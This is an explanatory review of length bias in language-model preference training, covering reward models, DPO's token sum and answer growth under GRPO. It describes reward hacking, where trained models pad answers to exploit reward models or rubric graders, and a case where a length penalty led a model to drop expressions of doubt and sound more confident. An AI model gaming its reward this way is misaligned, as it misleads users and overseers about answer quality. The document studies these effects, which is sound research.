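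Lamparth and colleagues also tested subtracting a penalty from the reward for every token. The strongest penalty shortened answers to 170 tokens and left accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, unchanged. But accuracy on TriviaQA, where the model writes answers to factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's stated confidence rose slightly. The researchers think the training pressure moved from length to confidence, since expressing doubt takes words and reward models tend to score it lower. They suggest that the balancing experiments of 2023 may have had a similar flaw, or may have removed useful information along with the bias. Singhal and colleagues did not track any other features of the answers, so their data can't show whether either happened.

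The bias has also changed since 2023. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five reward models on grade-school mathematics. They measured how often each model preferred a correct answer to a wrong one, first with the correct answer at about 170 words, then with it padded to about 480. An older model favoured the padded answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove length bias, sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) also found that ordinary reward models penalised long answers in mathematics.

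Skywork-Reward-V2 was one of the five models Fein and colleagues tested, yet answers still doubled in length in the chat experiments by Li and colleagues. The direction of the bias may depend on the task. In data from *PIKA* (2025), with five answers to each of 5,000 prompts, reward and length had a correlation of 0.31. The longest answer was preferred for 30.8% of prompts, compared with the 20% expected by chance. This preference for length is much weaker than the one Singhal and colleagues found, but optimisation can amplify a weak preference.

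Answers can also get longer when the reward includes no learned preference for length. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen2.5 model on medical and scientific questions, using an AI grader that checked each answer against a list of criteria. Answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Judges who had the list preferred the trained model, but judges without it preferred the original. Most of the criteria were about whether an answer included some piece of content, and a longer answer has more chances to include it. The evidence linking the criteria to length is only correlational.

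In models that reason before answering, the growth in length can occur mostly in the reasoning. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report on an NVIDIA model, describes rapid growth of this kind during RLHF. The reward model judged only the final answer, so it could not have rewarded the length of the reasoning directly.

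## Why a reward model learns length first

In experiments by Singhal and colleagues, people preferred longer answers only slightly more often than shorter ones, yet the reward models trained on their choices relied heavily on length. Simplicity bias could explain the difference. A reward model is a neural network, usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single score, so it should also favour simple rules such as "longer is better". Length would then be a shortcut feature, an easily learned property that correlates with the right label but isn't what the label is meant to measure. If this is right, simplicity bias makes answers longer through its effect on the reward model.

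### The cost of a better rule

Marty and colleagues describe simplicity bias in terms of compression. Suppose two people have the same list of answer pairs, but only one of them knows which answers people preferred. She wants to send these labels to the other person in as few bits as possible. She can first send a rule that predicts the labels, then whatever extra information he needs to recover the labels exactly. For N pairs, the cost is

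total bits = L(rule) + N · H,

where L is the number of bits it takes to describe the rule and H is the average number of bits per label once he has the rule. Marty and colleagues propose that training leads a network to roughly the rule with the lowest total. The cost of the rule is fixed, while the cost of the labels grows with every pair, so a complex rule is only worth its cost when there is enough data.

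An invented example shows how this could favour length. A length rule ("the longer answer wins") costs 10 bits and is right 60% of the time, which brings the cost of each label down from 1 bit to 0.971. A quality rule has to assess accuracy, relevance and clarity. It costs 5,000 bits but is right 80% of the time, so each label costs only 0.722 bits. The total costs in bits are:

| Preference pairs | No rule | Length rule | Quality rule |
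|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 107 | 5,072 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 9,720 | 12,219 |
| 20,000 | 20,000 | 19,429 | 19,439 |
| 40,000 | 40,000 | 38,848 | 33,877 |

The length rule becomes worthwhile after about 340 pairs, and the quality rule overtakes it only after about 20,000.

The example also shows how a reward model can exaggerate a mild preference. A network that has learned only the length rule will rank the longer answer first in every pair, even though people did so in only 60% of them. The difference in score may be small (about 0.41 under the usual loss, since σ(0.41) is about 0.6), but it always favors the longer answer, and reinforcement learning can exploit it.

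Real preference data can leave little room to improve on length as a rule. In the WebGPT data, the ordinary reward model was only about six percentage points more accurate than always choosing the longer answer. Over 19,600 pairs, that improvement reduces the number of bits needed to encode the preference labels by only about 570, so anything the reward model learned beyond length had to take very few bits to describe. The same calculation gives about 9,000 bits for each of the other two datasets that Singhal and colleagues used, where more of the gain in reward was independent of length. These figures are rough because the calculation assumes that every prediction is equally confident.

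The number of bits a rule takes also depends on what the network has already learned. Marty and colleagues point out that pretraining reduces the number needed for complex features. Reward models usually start from language models that have learned a lot about facts and good writing, so a quality rule might need far fewer than 5,000 extra bits.

### Tests on images

Marty and colleagues tested their account on images of handwritten digits, not on reward models. They trained small networks to tell whether a digit was 5 or higher. In one set-up, the digit's shape always predicted the correct answer, while its colour, a much simpler feature, predicted it 75% of the time. The networks relied on colour when trained on few images and on shape when trained on more.

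In a second set-up, shape gave the right answer only 85% of the time. Colour was useless by itself, because its meaning was reversed in half the images. A pattern at the edge of each image showed which meaning applied, but using it required memorising 100 patterns. Networks relied on shape when trained on a moderate amount of data, and on colour and the patterns when trained on a lot. More data doesn't always lead a network to the feature its developers want.

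To predict when these switches would happen, the team measured how many bits each feature required. They trained networks on data in which only that feature predicted the label, then added up the extra bits needed to encode the labels before the networks had fully learned the feature. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across many variations of the task.

This method defines a "simple" feature as one that a network can learn from few examples, so it is unsurprising that networks trained on little data used the simple features. The account also did well at predicting when networks would switch to other features, which is a more meaningful test. But the networks had only two hidden layers and started from random weights. The experiment also compared networks trained on different amounts of data, rather than one network at different points in training, so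 it doesn't directly show the order in which a single network learns features.

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguished how well a feature predicts the label from how easily a network can extract it, which they called availability. They gave networks two features, and the main one predicted the label correctly 90% of the time. When the other feature was equally reliable but had a larger effect on the input, the networks preferred it. When its effect was 64 times as large, the networks relied on it too much even though it was correct only 85% of the time. This bias was stronger in deeper networks and small in linear models.

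In a version with images, a standard image classifier favoured the colour of the larger of two shapes, even when the smaller shape's colour was more reliable. A large feature isn't necessarily simple, but Hermann and colleagues also increased the bias by passing the main feature through extra layers of transformation, which is closer to making it complex. Length may be similarly available, since every token in an answer contributes to it, but they didn't test length.

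### Length inside reward models

*Loose lips sink ships*, the 2023 paper on controlling length during PPO, based its remedy on the idea of a shortcut. The researchers trained two networks together to predict people's preferences, a main one with 7 billion weights and a smaller one with 560 million. They gave the smaller network a higher learning rate and added noise to its inputs, meant to blur an answer's meaning but leave its length detectable. They expected the smaller network to learn the length bias so that the main one could learn what people wanted, and they used only the main network's scores for PPO.

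In one set of runs, ordinary PPO lengthened answers by 34% and the modified version by 14%. PPO guided by the small network alone lengthened them by 33%, which fits the idea that the ordinary reward model had learned mostly simple cues. However, when the researchers compared the two kinds of network at four model sizes, the accuracy of the network meant to capture only bias was always within a percentage point of the main network's. The bias network may therefore have learned much more than length.

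Fein and colleagues provide more direct evidence that length is a simple feature inside a reward model. In their test with padded mathematics solutions, described earlier, they subtracted a reward model's average internal activity on the short solutions from its average on the padded ones. This gave a single direction in the model's internal space, which they could remove before the model computed its score. The table shows how often five reward models scored a correct solution above a wrong one of about 184 words. Guessing would give 50%.

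| Reward model | Short correct solution | Padded correct solution | Padded, length direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | 46.6 |
| Skywork, Qwen3-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 75.9 |
| Skywork, Qwen3-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
| Skywork, Llama-3.1-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 69.8 |
| AllenAI, Llama-3.1-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 75.5 |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, could not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones when they were about equally long. Its 83.7% accuracy came from preferring longer text, and removing the length direction reduced its accuracy to roughly chance. It seems to have learned the simple length rule but not how to judge correctness, as the compression account would predict if correctness was too complex for it to learn. Another possibility is that an older, weaker model like DeBERTa might not have been able to judge mathematics with any amount of data.

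The four newer models could usually recognise a correct solution, but they did 7.5 to 25 percentage points worse when that solution was padded. Their developers' efforts to remove length bias seem to have left them with the opposite bias. "Shorter is better" is as simple a rule as "longer is better". Simplicity bias can therefore help explain why a reward model relies on length, but the model's preference for long answers over short ones must come from the data.

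The newer models don't penalise length everywhere. On RewardBench 2, a broad benchmark for reward models, the Llama-based Skywork model's scores still had a correlation of 0.27 with length, compared with 0.61 for DeBERTa. The padding may also have introduced mistakes into the mathematics, which a good reward model should penalise. Removing one direction recovered only about two of the 7.5 points that the Llama-based Skywork model had lost, so a single direction doesn't capture everything about length. Removing a direction still worked much better for length than for sycophancy, where it couldn't reduce agreement with users' wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other problems.

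In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) studied how this reliance on surface features changes during training. They rewrote the preferred answers in a dataset to neutralise features such as formatting, verbosity and tone. They then trained a reward model, giving less weight to pairs whose scores changed a lot after the rewriting. The model's accuracy on one benchmark rose from 69.0% to 73.1% when they updated these measurements throughout training, but fell to 66.4% when they used measurements from before training.

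Liu and colleagues conclude that a reward model comes to rely on shortcuts as it learns, so measurements from before training can identify the wrong pairs. They did not separate length from the other features or check whether the model learned about length before quality. There is therefore much better evidence that reward models rely on length than that they learn it first.

### Whether people want longer answers

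A reward model that favours long answers may reflect what people want. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes a method for removing length bias but acknowledges that people often prefer detailed answers and sometimes ask for them. If so, a reward model whose scores don't correlate with length would also be wrong.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* that length matters mainly because longer answers contain more information. They divide an answer's quality into desirability, which includes correctness and consistency, and information mass. They measure information mass by conditional entropy, roughly the number of bits needed to specify the answer to someone who already knows the question.

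One experiment used GPT-4 as the judge to compare its ordinary answers with versions written under different instructions. Repeating an answer three times triples its length but adds almost no information, and the repeated answers lost to the originals more often than they won. Long answers filled with broad, unrelated details also lost more often than they won. When the instructions changed only the amount of information, detailed answers did best and concise ones worst. Answers written under a prompt asking for detailed, relevant and logical responses won 70% of comparisons with the ordinary answers.

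GPT-4's preferences therefore depended on more than token count. If reward models behave the same way, their apparent preference for length may partly be a preference for content, which is a more complex feature. But conditional entropy measures how unpredictable a text is, not how useful it is, so it can't show whether readers wanted the extra content. In one example from the paper, GPT-4 preferred a long discussion of whether a tweet was offensive, while people preferred a much shorter one. In these experiments, GPT-4 was also instructed to act as a judge, so a reward model trained on preference pairs might behave differently.

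In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared models' judgments with people's. They used a language model to create pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. Four reward models and three AI judges ranked the same kinds of pairs.

Averaged over the five features, the models' choices differed from the human majority's 39.4% of the time, which suggests that the models were not only reproducing human preferences. The features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's choices. If anything, people slightly disliked the features.

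People liked lists about as much as the reward models did. In the models' training data, when only one answer had a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time, so the models' preference for lists does seem to reflect a real human preference. People and the models disagreed more about length, although the models' preference was moderate, with the verbose version winning 60.1% of the time. Some of the verbose versions also added real content. In the published example about the benefits of exercise, the longer answer specifies 30 minutes of activity a day and mentions the stress hormone cortisol.

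Length can also become a shortcut when nobody has compared the answers or shown a preference for longer ones. In one test in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, a network had to recognise expert answers from only the length and topic of each answer, and it relied on length.

The two explanations are compatible. People sometimes want fuller answers, so length helps predict their choices. If a reward model can detect length more easily than the qualities people care about, it may favor longer answers even where people wouldn't. This would explain both why people often choose longer answers in preference data and why reward models favor length more strongly than people do.

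### The missing experiment

None of these studies varied how simple length is for a reward model to detect while keeping its predictive value fixed, so simplicity is a plausible but undemonstrated cause of length bias. A reward model might rely on length only because length is one of the better predictors in noisy data. Researchers could test whether simplicity matters by replacing length with artificial features that predict people's choices equally well but differ in complexity, then checking whether reward models rely more on the simpler ones.

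*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), a study of DPO, calls length differences a trivial shortcut in some of its preference pairs. It notes that directly changing stylistic features during training would show whether they cause worse performance, but that this is impractical in a large, varied dataset.

The closest test in language models comes from *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023). The researchers estimated how many bits it took to extract an intended feature and an unintended one from GPT-2's internal activity. Depending on the task, the unintended feature took between about a fifth and more than five times as many bits as the intended one. Training favoured features that were easier to extract. This supports the general mechanism, but the tasks were based on sentiment and toxicity, and the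 researchers studied the language model, not a reward model.

### Correcting only for length

The compression account also predicts that removing length bias can lead a reward model to learn another shortcut instead. In the invented example, suppose developers balance the data so that length no longer predicts people's choices, but a second simple rule, "the more confident answer wins", takes 50 bits to describe and is right 58% of the time. With 10,000 pairs, the reward model would switch from the length rule to the confidence rule. It would adopt the quality rule after about 19,000 pairs instead of 20,000, so removing the length shortcut would barely help it learn quality sooner.

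Lamparth and colleagues call this kind of outcome reward bias substitution. Their main example is the length penalty described earlier, which shortened a model's answers but made it less accurate on factual questions. In runs without the penalty, accuracy and stated confidence stayed at their original levels, so the penalty must have caused the change. With the strongest penalty, average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and the model's stated confidence became a worse guide to whether an answer was correct.

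At its strongest setting, the length penalty subtracted 8 units of reward per 100 tokens, so a ten-token expression of doubt lowered the reward by 0.8. Fein and colleagues found that even without a penalty, beginning a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure" made their five reward models, on average, about 23 percentage points less likely to prefer it to a wrong answer. A length penalty adds to the incentive to leave out the hedge.

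Ordinary tests of reward models can miss these effects because they use a fixed collection of answers, while reinforcement learning generates new ones. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score computed on a fixed collection can always distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias elsewhere or removes useful information. They constructed four starting models for which the same reward model gets identical test results but training leads to different outcomes. It would help to measure quality and the other biased features on answers from the trained models, but not to know the true quality of every answer in the fixed collection.

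They also re-examined a published method that adjusts rewards for length. Across all answers to a set of chat prompts, it reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, all four newer reward models favoured shorter answers after the adjustment, three of them with a stronger correlation than before. Reinforcement learning depends on the differences between answers to the same prompt, so the first measurement made the method look much better than it was.

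Removing the length direction worked better. It reduced the average size of the correlation within prompts from 0.10 to 0.04. On four of the five reward models, it also improved the quality of the answers chosen from 64 candidates, as measured by AlpacaEval's length-corrected win rate. However, this test didn't measure whether the chosen answers had become more confident or flattering. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 papers on reducing biases in preference training, and none reported enough evidence to rule out that one bias had replaced another.

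## Direct preference optimization and the sum over tokens

DPO has no separate reward model to correct, yet it also lengthened answers on all three datasets Singhal and colleagues used. The cause could be the data, because preferred answers are often slightly longer than rejected ones. It could also be the DPO loss, which sums a quantity over every token and so might give long answers too much weight.

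### The implicit reward

DPO has the same goal as RLHF, so its ideal model has the form described earlier for PPO. With β as the weight of the KL penalty, p_ref as the reference model and r as the reward,

p(y | x) = p_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities of all answers add up to one. The next step, as Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, set it out, is to take logarithms and solve for the reward:

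r(x, y) = β · log( p(y | x) / p_ref(y | x) ) + β · log Z(x).

Nobody can compute Z(x), because it sums over every possible answer. But the usual loss for a reward model depends only on the difference between two answers' rewards, and Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels. What remains is the DPO loss. The first term on the right acts as the reward, and researchers call it the implicit reward. Since an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, the implicit reward is a sum over tokens:

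implicit reward = β · Σ log( p(token | prompt and earlier tokens) / p_ref(the same) ).

If training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.01, each token becomes about 1% more likely than under the reference model. These increases add up to 4 for a 400-token answer and 1 for a 100-token answer. With β at 0.1, a common setting, the longer answer's implicit reward is higher by 0.3. This lowers the loss on any pair in which people preferred the longer answer, although the model has learned nothing about the content of either.

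The same shift raises the loss on pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer, by slightly more than it lowers the loss on the other pairs. If the longer answer wins half of the pairs, the average loss rises from 0.693 to 0.704, so training would undo the shift. If it wins 60%, the average loss falls to 0.674, so training would keep the shift. The sum therefore gives DPO an easy way to fit a preference for length, but in this example DPO learns that preference only if the labels favor longer answers.

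DPO can also exaggerate a mild preference when β is small. In the ideal solution, a reward advantage of c multiplies an answer's odds by exp(c/β). Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write a long or a short version, and people choose the long one 60% of the time, which corresponds to an advantage of 0.405. The ideal model then writes the long version 69% of the time with β at 0.5, and 98% of the time with β at 0.1. This effect doesn't depend on the number of tokens, and it applies equally to RLHF.

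### Answers longer than the training examples

Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on two sets of human preferences. In Anthropic's dialogue data, preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. In a set of Reddit post summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. After DPO, the models wrote answers about twice as long on average, well beyond the length of both the preferred and the rejected ones. The team tried β at 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, and smaller values gave longer answers, as the calculation above predicts.

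Most of the growth in length came early. On the dialogue data, answers became almost twice as long as the SFT model's within the first tenth of a pass. The win rate, as judged by GPT-4, peaked at the same point. After that, only the answers' length and the model's distance from the reference model kept rising. In a second run with a length penalty, answers grew little early on. That model improved steadily over two passes and finished with a higher win rate than the first, with answers just over half as long.

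Park and colleagues suspect that the model trained with ordinary DPO quickly learned to write longer answers and then failed to learn harder features of the preferences. Their result is better evidence than any of the reward-model studies that preference training picks up length before quality. However, it comes from one small model, and GPT-4's preference for long answers may have contributed to the early peak.

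Park and colleagues also found that the implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the preferred and rejected answers in the dataset. But on answers that the trained models wrote themselves, length explained 30% to 46% of the reward's variance. The team concludes that DPO, like RLHF, exploits a reward's errors outside the range of its training data.

Some of the second correlation would probably appear without any such error. A model tends to generate tokens to which it assigns a higher probability than the reference model does, so the log-ratios are positive on average and add up over a long answer. The result for the dataset's own answers is more informative, because it shows that summing over more tokens doesn't automatically produce a higher reward.

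### The case against the sum

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, attribute the bias toward long answers to the loss as well as the data. They argue that summing over tokens overstates the reward of a preferred answer when it is longer than the rejected one, so these pairs dominate training. When the preferred answer is shorter, its reward is understated and the pair has too little influence on training.

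The formula for DPO's updates supports only part of this. Each update is proportional to

σ( −margin ) · ( gradient of log p(preferred) − gradient of log p(rejected) ),

where the margin is the preferred answer's lead in implicit reward. An overstated margin makes the first factor smaller. In the example with a lead of 0.3, the factor is 0.43 if people preferred the longer answer and 0.57 if they preferred the shorter one. The second factor can grow with length, since a long answer has more tokens to adjust. The two effects pull in opposite directions, and the formula alone doesn't settle which is stronger.

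Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, base a different argument on how sensitive the loss is to each answer's probability. Its sensitivity to the preferred answer's probability, divided by its sensitivity to the rejected answer's, is p(rejected)/p(preferred). A long answer has a tiny probability, so this ratio is very large when the preferred answer is the longer one. They infer that DPO mainly raises the probability of long preferred answers. But the update formula above uses log-probabilities, and the loss is equally sensitive to those of both answers, whatever their lengths.

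Theoretical accounts still disagree about how DPO affects answer length. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), DPO's gradient encourages verbosity if the answers labelled as preferred are systematically longer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) argues instead that the plain sum implicitly penalises verbosity because long answers have lower log-probabilities. That is true of raw log-probabilities, but DPO subtracts the reference model's log-probability for the same answer. Every answer therefore has an implicit reward of zero at the start of training, when the trained model and the reference model are identical.

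### Repairing the loss

Park and colleagues kept the sum and added a length term. They subtracted α for every token from the reward that DPO is meant to maximise, then repeated the derivation. The preferred answer's lead inside the loss becomes

(difference in implicit reward) + α · (length of preferred answer − length of rejected answer).

When the longer answer won, the new term already accounts for part of the preference, so the model learns less from that pair. It learns more from pairs in which the shorter answer won. Runs with this term and a low β matched the answer lengths of ordinary runs with β at 0.5, but their win rates were nearly 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summaries.

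Other repairs change the sum itself:

- **Length normalisation** divides each answer's summed log-ratios by its number of tokens. The 400-token and 100-token answers in the example both get 0.01. SimPO, another method from 2024, averages log-probabilities in this way and also drops the reference model.
- **Down-sampling**, which Lu and colleagues call SamPO, picks tokens at random from the longer answer until it has as many as the shorter one contains. It adds up only those, so both answers get 1.
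- **Length desensitisation**, or LD-DPO, is the method of Liu and colleagues. It counts the longer answer's tokens fully up to the length of the shorter answer and multiplies the log-probabilities of the rest by a number α between 0 and 1. With α at 0.5, the longer answer's total falls from 4 to 2.5.

Liu and colleagues compared these methods on six models, using the UltraFeedback preference dataset. The table gives average tokens per answer on AlpacaEval 2.

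| Model | Before | DPO | Length term | SimPO | SamPO | LD-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B, base | 220 | 266 | 198 | 246 | 259 | 208 |
| Llama-2-13B, chat | 452 | 487 | 461 | 471 | 484 | 449 |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 167 | 235 | 155 | 194 | 200 | 144 |
| Llama-3-8B, instruct | 326 | 393 | 318 | 374 | 368 | 308 |
| Qwen2-7B, base | 173 | 204 | 168 | 181 | 187 | 155 |
| Qwen2-7B, instruct | 373 | 437 | 365 | 430 | 399 | 356 |

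The models marked "base" had a round of SFT before preference training. DPO lengthened answers in every case, by 8% to 41%. LD-DPO's answers were 8% to nearly 40% shorter than DPO's and had the highest length-corrected win rate on all six models. For the instruct and chat models, LD-DPO worked best with α between 0.3 and 0.6 rather than at zero, so the extra tokens carried some information about what people wanted.

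One further test fits poorly with the theory behind LD-DPO. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, applying LD-DPO's change only to preferred answers cut the average answer length from 393 tokens to 352, and applying it only to rejected answers cut it to 351. If DPO lengthened answers mainly by raising the probability of long preferred ones, changing only the rejected answers should have had a much smaller effect.

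Lu and colleagues' own results, also on UltraFeedback, were less consistent across models. DPO raised the average answer length of Tülu 2 13B from 262 tokens to 372, and a public DPO version of the model averaged 382, increases of 42% and 46%. The average was 339 with SamPO and 283 with a length-normalised version of DPO. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, however, went only from 421 tokens to 422 under DPO. Lu and colleagues suggest that its length was stable because Meta had already put the model through SFT, RLHF and DPO. Yet the same model's answers grew by 67 tokens in Liu and colleagues' tests. Its starting lengths in the two studies were almost 100 tokens apart, so the set-ups must have differed, and the stability may have been due more to Lu and colleagues' set-up than to the model.

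These fixes can also have unintended effects. On the Reddit summaries, SamPO's answers averaged 70 tokens, compared with 54 for ordinary DPO. On the dialogue data, SimPO shortened Pythia's answers to an average of 15 tokens, and one reply was just "Sure!".

In *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization*, Oi, Ukai and colleagues (2026) point out that DPO passes one total for the whole answer through σ, as if the answer were a single unit of feedback. Their method instead splits each answer into segments, applies σ to each segment and then sums the results. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 40.3% to 45.8%. They compared quality but not answer length, so the results don't show whether moving the sum outside σ affects verbosity.

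### Short answers with the sum left in

*Triple Preference Optimization* (Saeidi, Verma and colleagues, 2024) presents a counterexample to the idea that the sum is enough to make models verbose. For each prompt, its method, TPO, compares a preferred answer with a rejected one, using summed log-probabilities, and also imitates a third "gold" answer. On Arena-Hard, TPO was among the three methods with the shortest answers in every setting, and the paper concludes that summation doesn't cause verbosity.

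The result is more striking because TPO has no reference model. Without one, a long preferred answer starts with a far lower score than a short rejected one, and the loss pushes hardest on the pairs that the model ranks wrongly. This should increase the pressure towards long answers.

But TPO differs from DPO in too many ways to rule out the sum as a cause of long answers. Saeidi and colleagues attribute TPO's shorter answers to imitation of the gold answers, which were no shorter than the others in the data. A simpler comparison by Lu and colleagues supports this explanation. They kept the ordinary DPO loss, including the sum, and added imitation of the preferred answer. Tülu 2's answers fell from 372 tokens to 308, and Pythia's answers on the dialogue data fell from 250 to 41. Imitation gives a model direct examples of where to stop, and this can evidently outweigh any effect the sum has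 on length.

Saeidi and colleagues also tested a length-normalised version of TPO. Models trained with it wrote shorter answers than those trained with the summed version in three of four settings that started from a base model, so the sum may have had some effect after all. But answers from the normalised version got longer again when the team required a larger margin for the preferred answer.

### Changing the labels or the loss

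If changing the loss shortens answers, that doesn't show that the loss made them long. A loss that makes length harder to learn will shorten answers even if all the pressure toward long answers comes from the labels. To separate the two causes, researchers have to change the labels and keep the loss, or the reverse, and measure answer length each time.

Lu and colleagues trained Tülu 2 on two subsets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, one in which the preferred answer was always longer and one in which it was always shorter. With ordinary DPO, the average score on five benchmarks was 51.0 for the first subset and 40.6 for the second. With SamPO, the scores were 50.8 and 49.7. The sum clearly affects how well DPO works when the preferred answers are shorter. But the published comparison covers only rewards and benchmark scores, not answer lengths, so it doesn't show whether DPO lengthens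 answers when the labels favour short ones.

The best evidence on length comes from *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, September 2026), which used about 31,000 judgments by 227 people. It keeps DPO's sum over tokens and adds a term for the annotators' bias. This term applies whenever one answer has at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. Training fits the model and the size of the bias together, so the bias term can account for part of the preference for long answers. The table shows average tokens per answer.

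| Method | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 289 | 310 |
| DPO | 385 | 378 |
| DPO with bias term | 335–341 | 344–347 |
| DPO with length term | 311 | 317 |
| SamPO | 421 | 383 |

Accounting for bias in the labels removed about half of the growth without changing the sum, while down-sampling, which changed the sum but not the labels, removed none of it. The length term removed 77% to 89%, but seems to have overcorrected. The model's implicit reward became less accurate at predicting people's choices on pairs that differed in length than on other pairs, which Ferrara and colleagues interpret as a new bias towards short answers.

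The same study shows that DPO can amplify a bias unrelated to length. The team added signatures to answers and used simulated annotators who favoured names typical of one gender. The SFT model signed with such names half the time, and after DPO it gave them a probability of 0.96. A name is only a few tokens, so the amplification can't have come from summing over hundreds of tokens.

Another result suggests that length is still a special case. The human annotators favoured Markdown formatting and length almost equally. DPO made the 0.5B model's answers a third longer but raised the share with Markdown only from 58% to 62%, which is within the margin of error. The sum over tokens could explain the difference, because a slight change at every token adds up over a long answer. The way models stop could also explain it, since making the end-of-sequence token slightly less likely at any point can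 extend the answer.

The labels therefore look like the main source of the pressure towards longer answers, and a low β amplifies it. The sum probably affects how easily answers lengthen under that pressure, but there is no good evidence that it lengthens them by itself. Developers can reduce the pressure before training by filtering preference pairs by length, as Olmo 3's developers did for that open model. To test the sum more cleanly, researchers could use pairs in which the longer answer wins exactly half the time, train one model with the summed loss and another with the normalised loss, and compare the lengths of the models' answers.

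Even that test couldn't determine how much of the growth is verbosity. Ferrara and colleagues proved that preference votes alone can't distinguish a bias shared by all annotators from a real difference in quality. If everyone chooses the longer answer, the votes look the same whether the extra text was useful or merely impressive. The figure of one half therefore depends partly on the team starting the bias term at zero and the model at its SFT version.

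## Longer reasoning when only correctness is rewarded

Answers often get much longer during RLVR, even though a program checks each one and no person or reward model rates long answers higher. The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek made by applying RLVR to a base model without SFT first. Olmo's developers later did the same with their own base model.

### The growth of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers

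*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a GRPO run of 10,400 steps. At each step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions in subjects such as mathematics, programming and logic. The reward gave equal weight to a correct result and to putting the reasoning and the answer between the right markers. During training, the average response grew steadily from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

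DeepSeek's researchers concluded that the model had learned to solve problems with "more thinking time". During training, it checked its work more often and tried more alternatives, and at one point it suddenly began using the word "wait" much more. The researchers attribute the growth in thinking time solely to "intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications".

Some of the team's choices must have affected length, though. They prompted the model to reason before answering. The KL penalty was weak, and every 400 steps they replaced the reference model with the latest version, so the penalty couldn't hold answers near their original length. At step 8,200 they raised the maximum length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and both length and accuracy jumped.

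A maximum length acts as a hidden penalty on long answers. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the model, explains that an answer that hits the limit earns nothing even if its reasoning was sound. The jump in accuracy after step 8,200 suggests that some of the extra reasoning was useful. But answers don't always grow to the limit. In two of the surveyed projects, they settled at about 5,000 tokens under a limit of 16,000 and about 9,000 under a limit of 24,000.

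R1-Zero's base model already had some of these habits before any reinforcement learning. When Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave it 500 mathematics questions in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, they found "wait" and "Aha" in its answers. R1-Zero's answers included self-reflection more often, but on nearly half of the questions they examined, answers with self-reflection were no more accurate than answers without it.

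### Dividing by length

Critics of DPO blamed its sum over tokens for long answers. In GRPO, the suspect is an average over tokens. Leaving out the KL penalty, the quantity that GRPO raises is usually written as

(1/G) · Σᵢ (1/nᵢ) · Σₜ min( ρ · Aᵢ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aᵢ ).

G is the number of answers to the prompt, nᵢ is the number of tokens in answer i, and Aᵢ is the answer's advantage, the group-relative score described earlier. ρ is a token's probability under the model being trained divided by its probability under the version that wrote the answer. The clip function limits how far one round of updates can move a token's probability.

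When training on a new group of answers begins, ρ is 1 everywhere, so each token gets a push of Aᵢ/nᵢ (ignoring the constant 1/G):

| Answer | Advantage | Push per token |
|---|---|---|
| Right, 200 tokens | +1 | +0.005 |
| Right, 2,000 tokens | +1 | +0.0005 |
| Wrong, 200 tokens | −1 | −0.005 |
| Wrong, 2,000 tokens | −1 | −0.0005 |

The long wrong answer gets a tenth of the short one's penalty per token, so GRPO discourages it less. GRPO also encourages the short right answer more than the long one. Liu, Chen and colleagues argue that this makes wrong answers get longer during training, and that some of the added length people had taken as a sign of better reasoning is a side effect of the formula.

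The two effects can cancel out. If long and short answers to a question are equally likely to be right, the advantages at each length average zero, and dividing by length leaves them at zero, so there is no overall pressure towards longer or shorter answers. The bias matters when the model can lengthen wrong answers separately from right ones. For example, if the reasoning has gone wrong in a recognisable way, a negative advantage is likely, and every further token reduces the penalty on each token.

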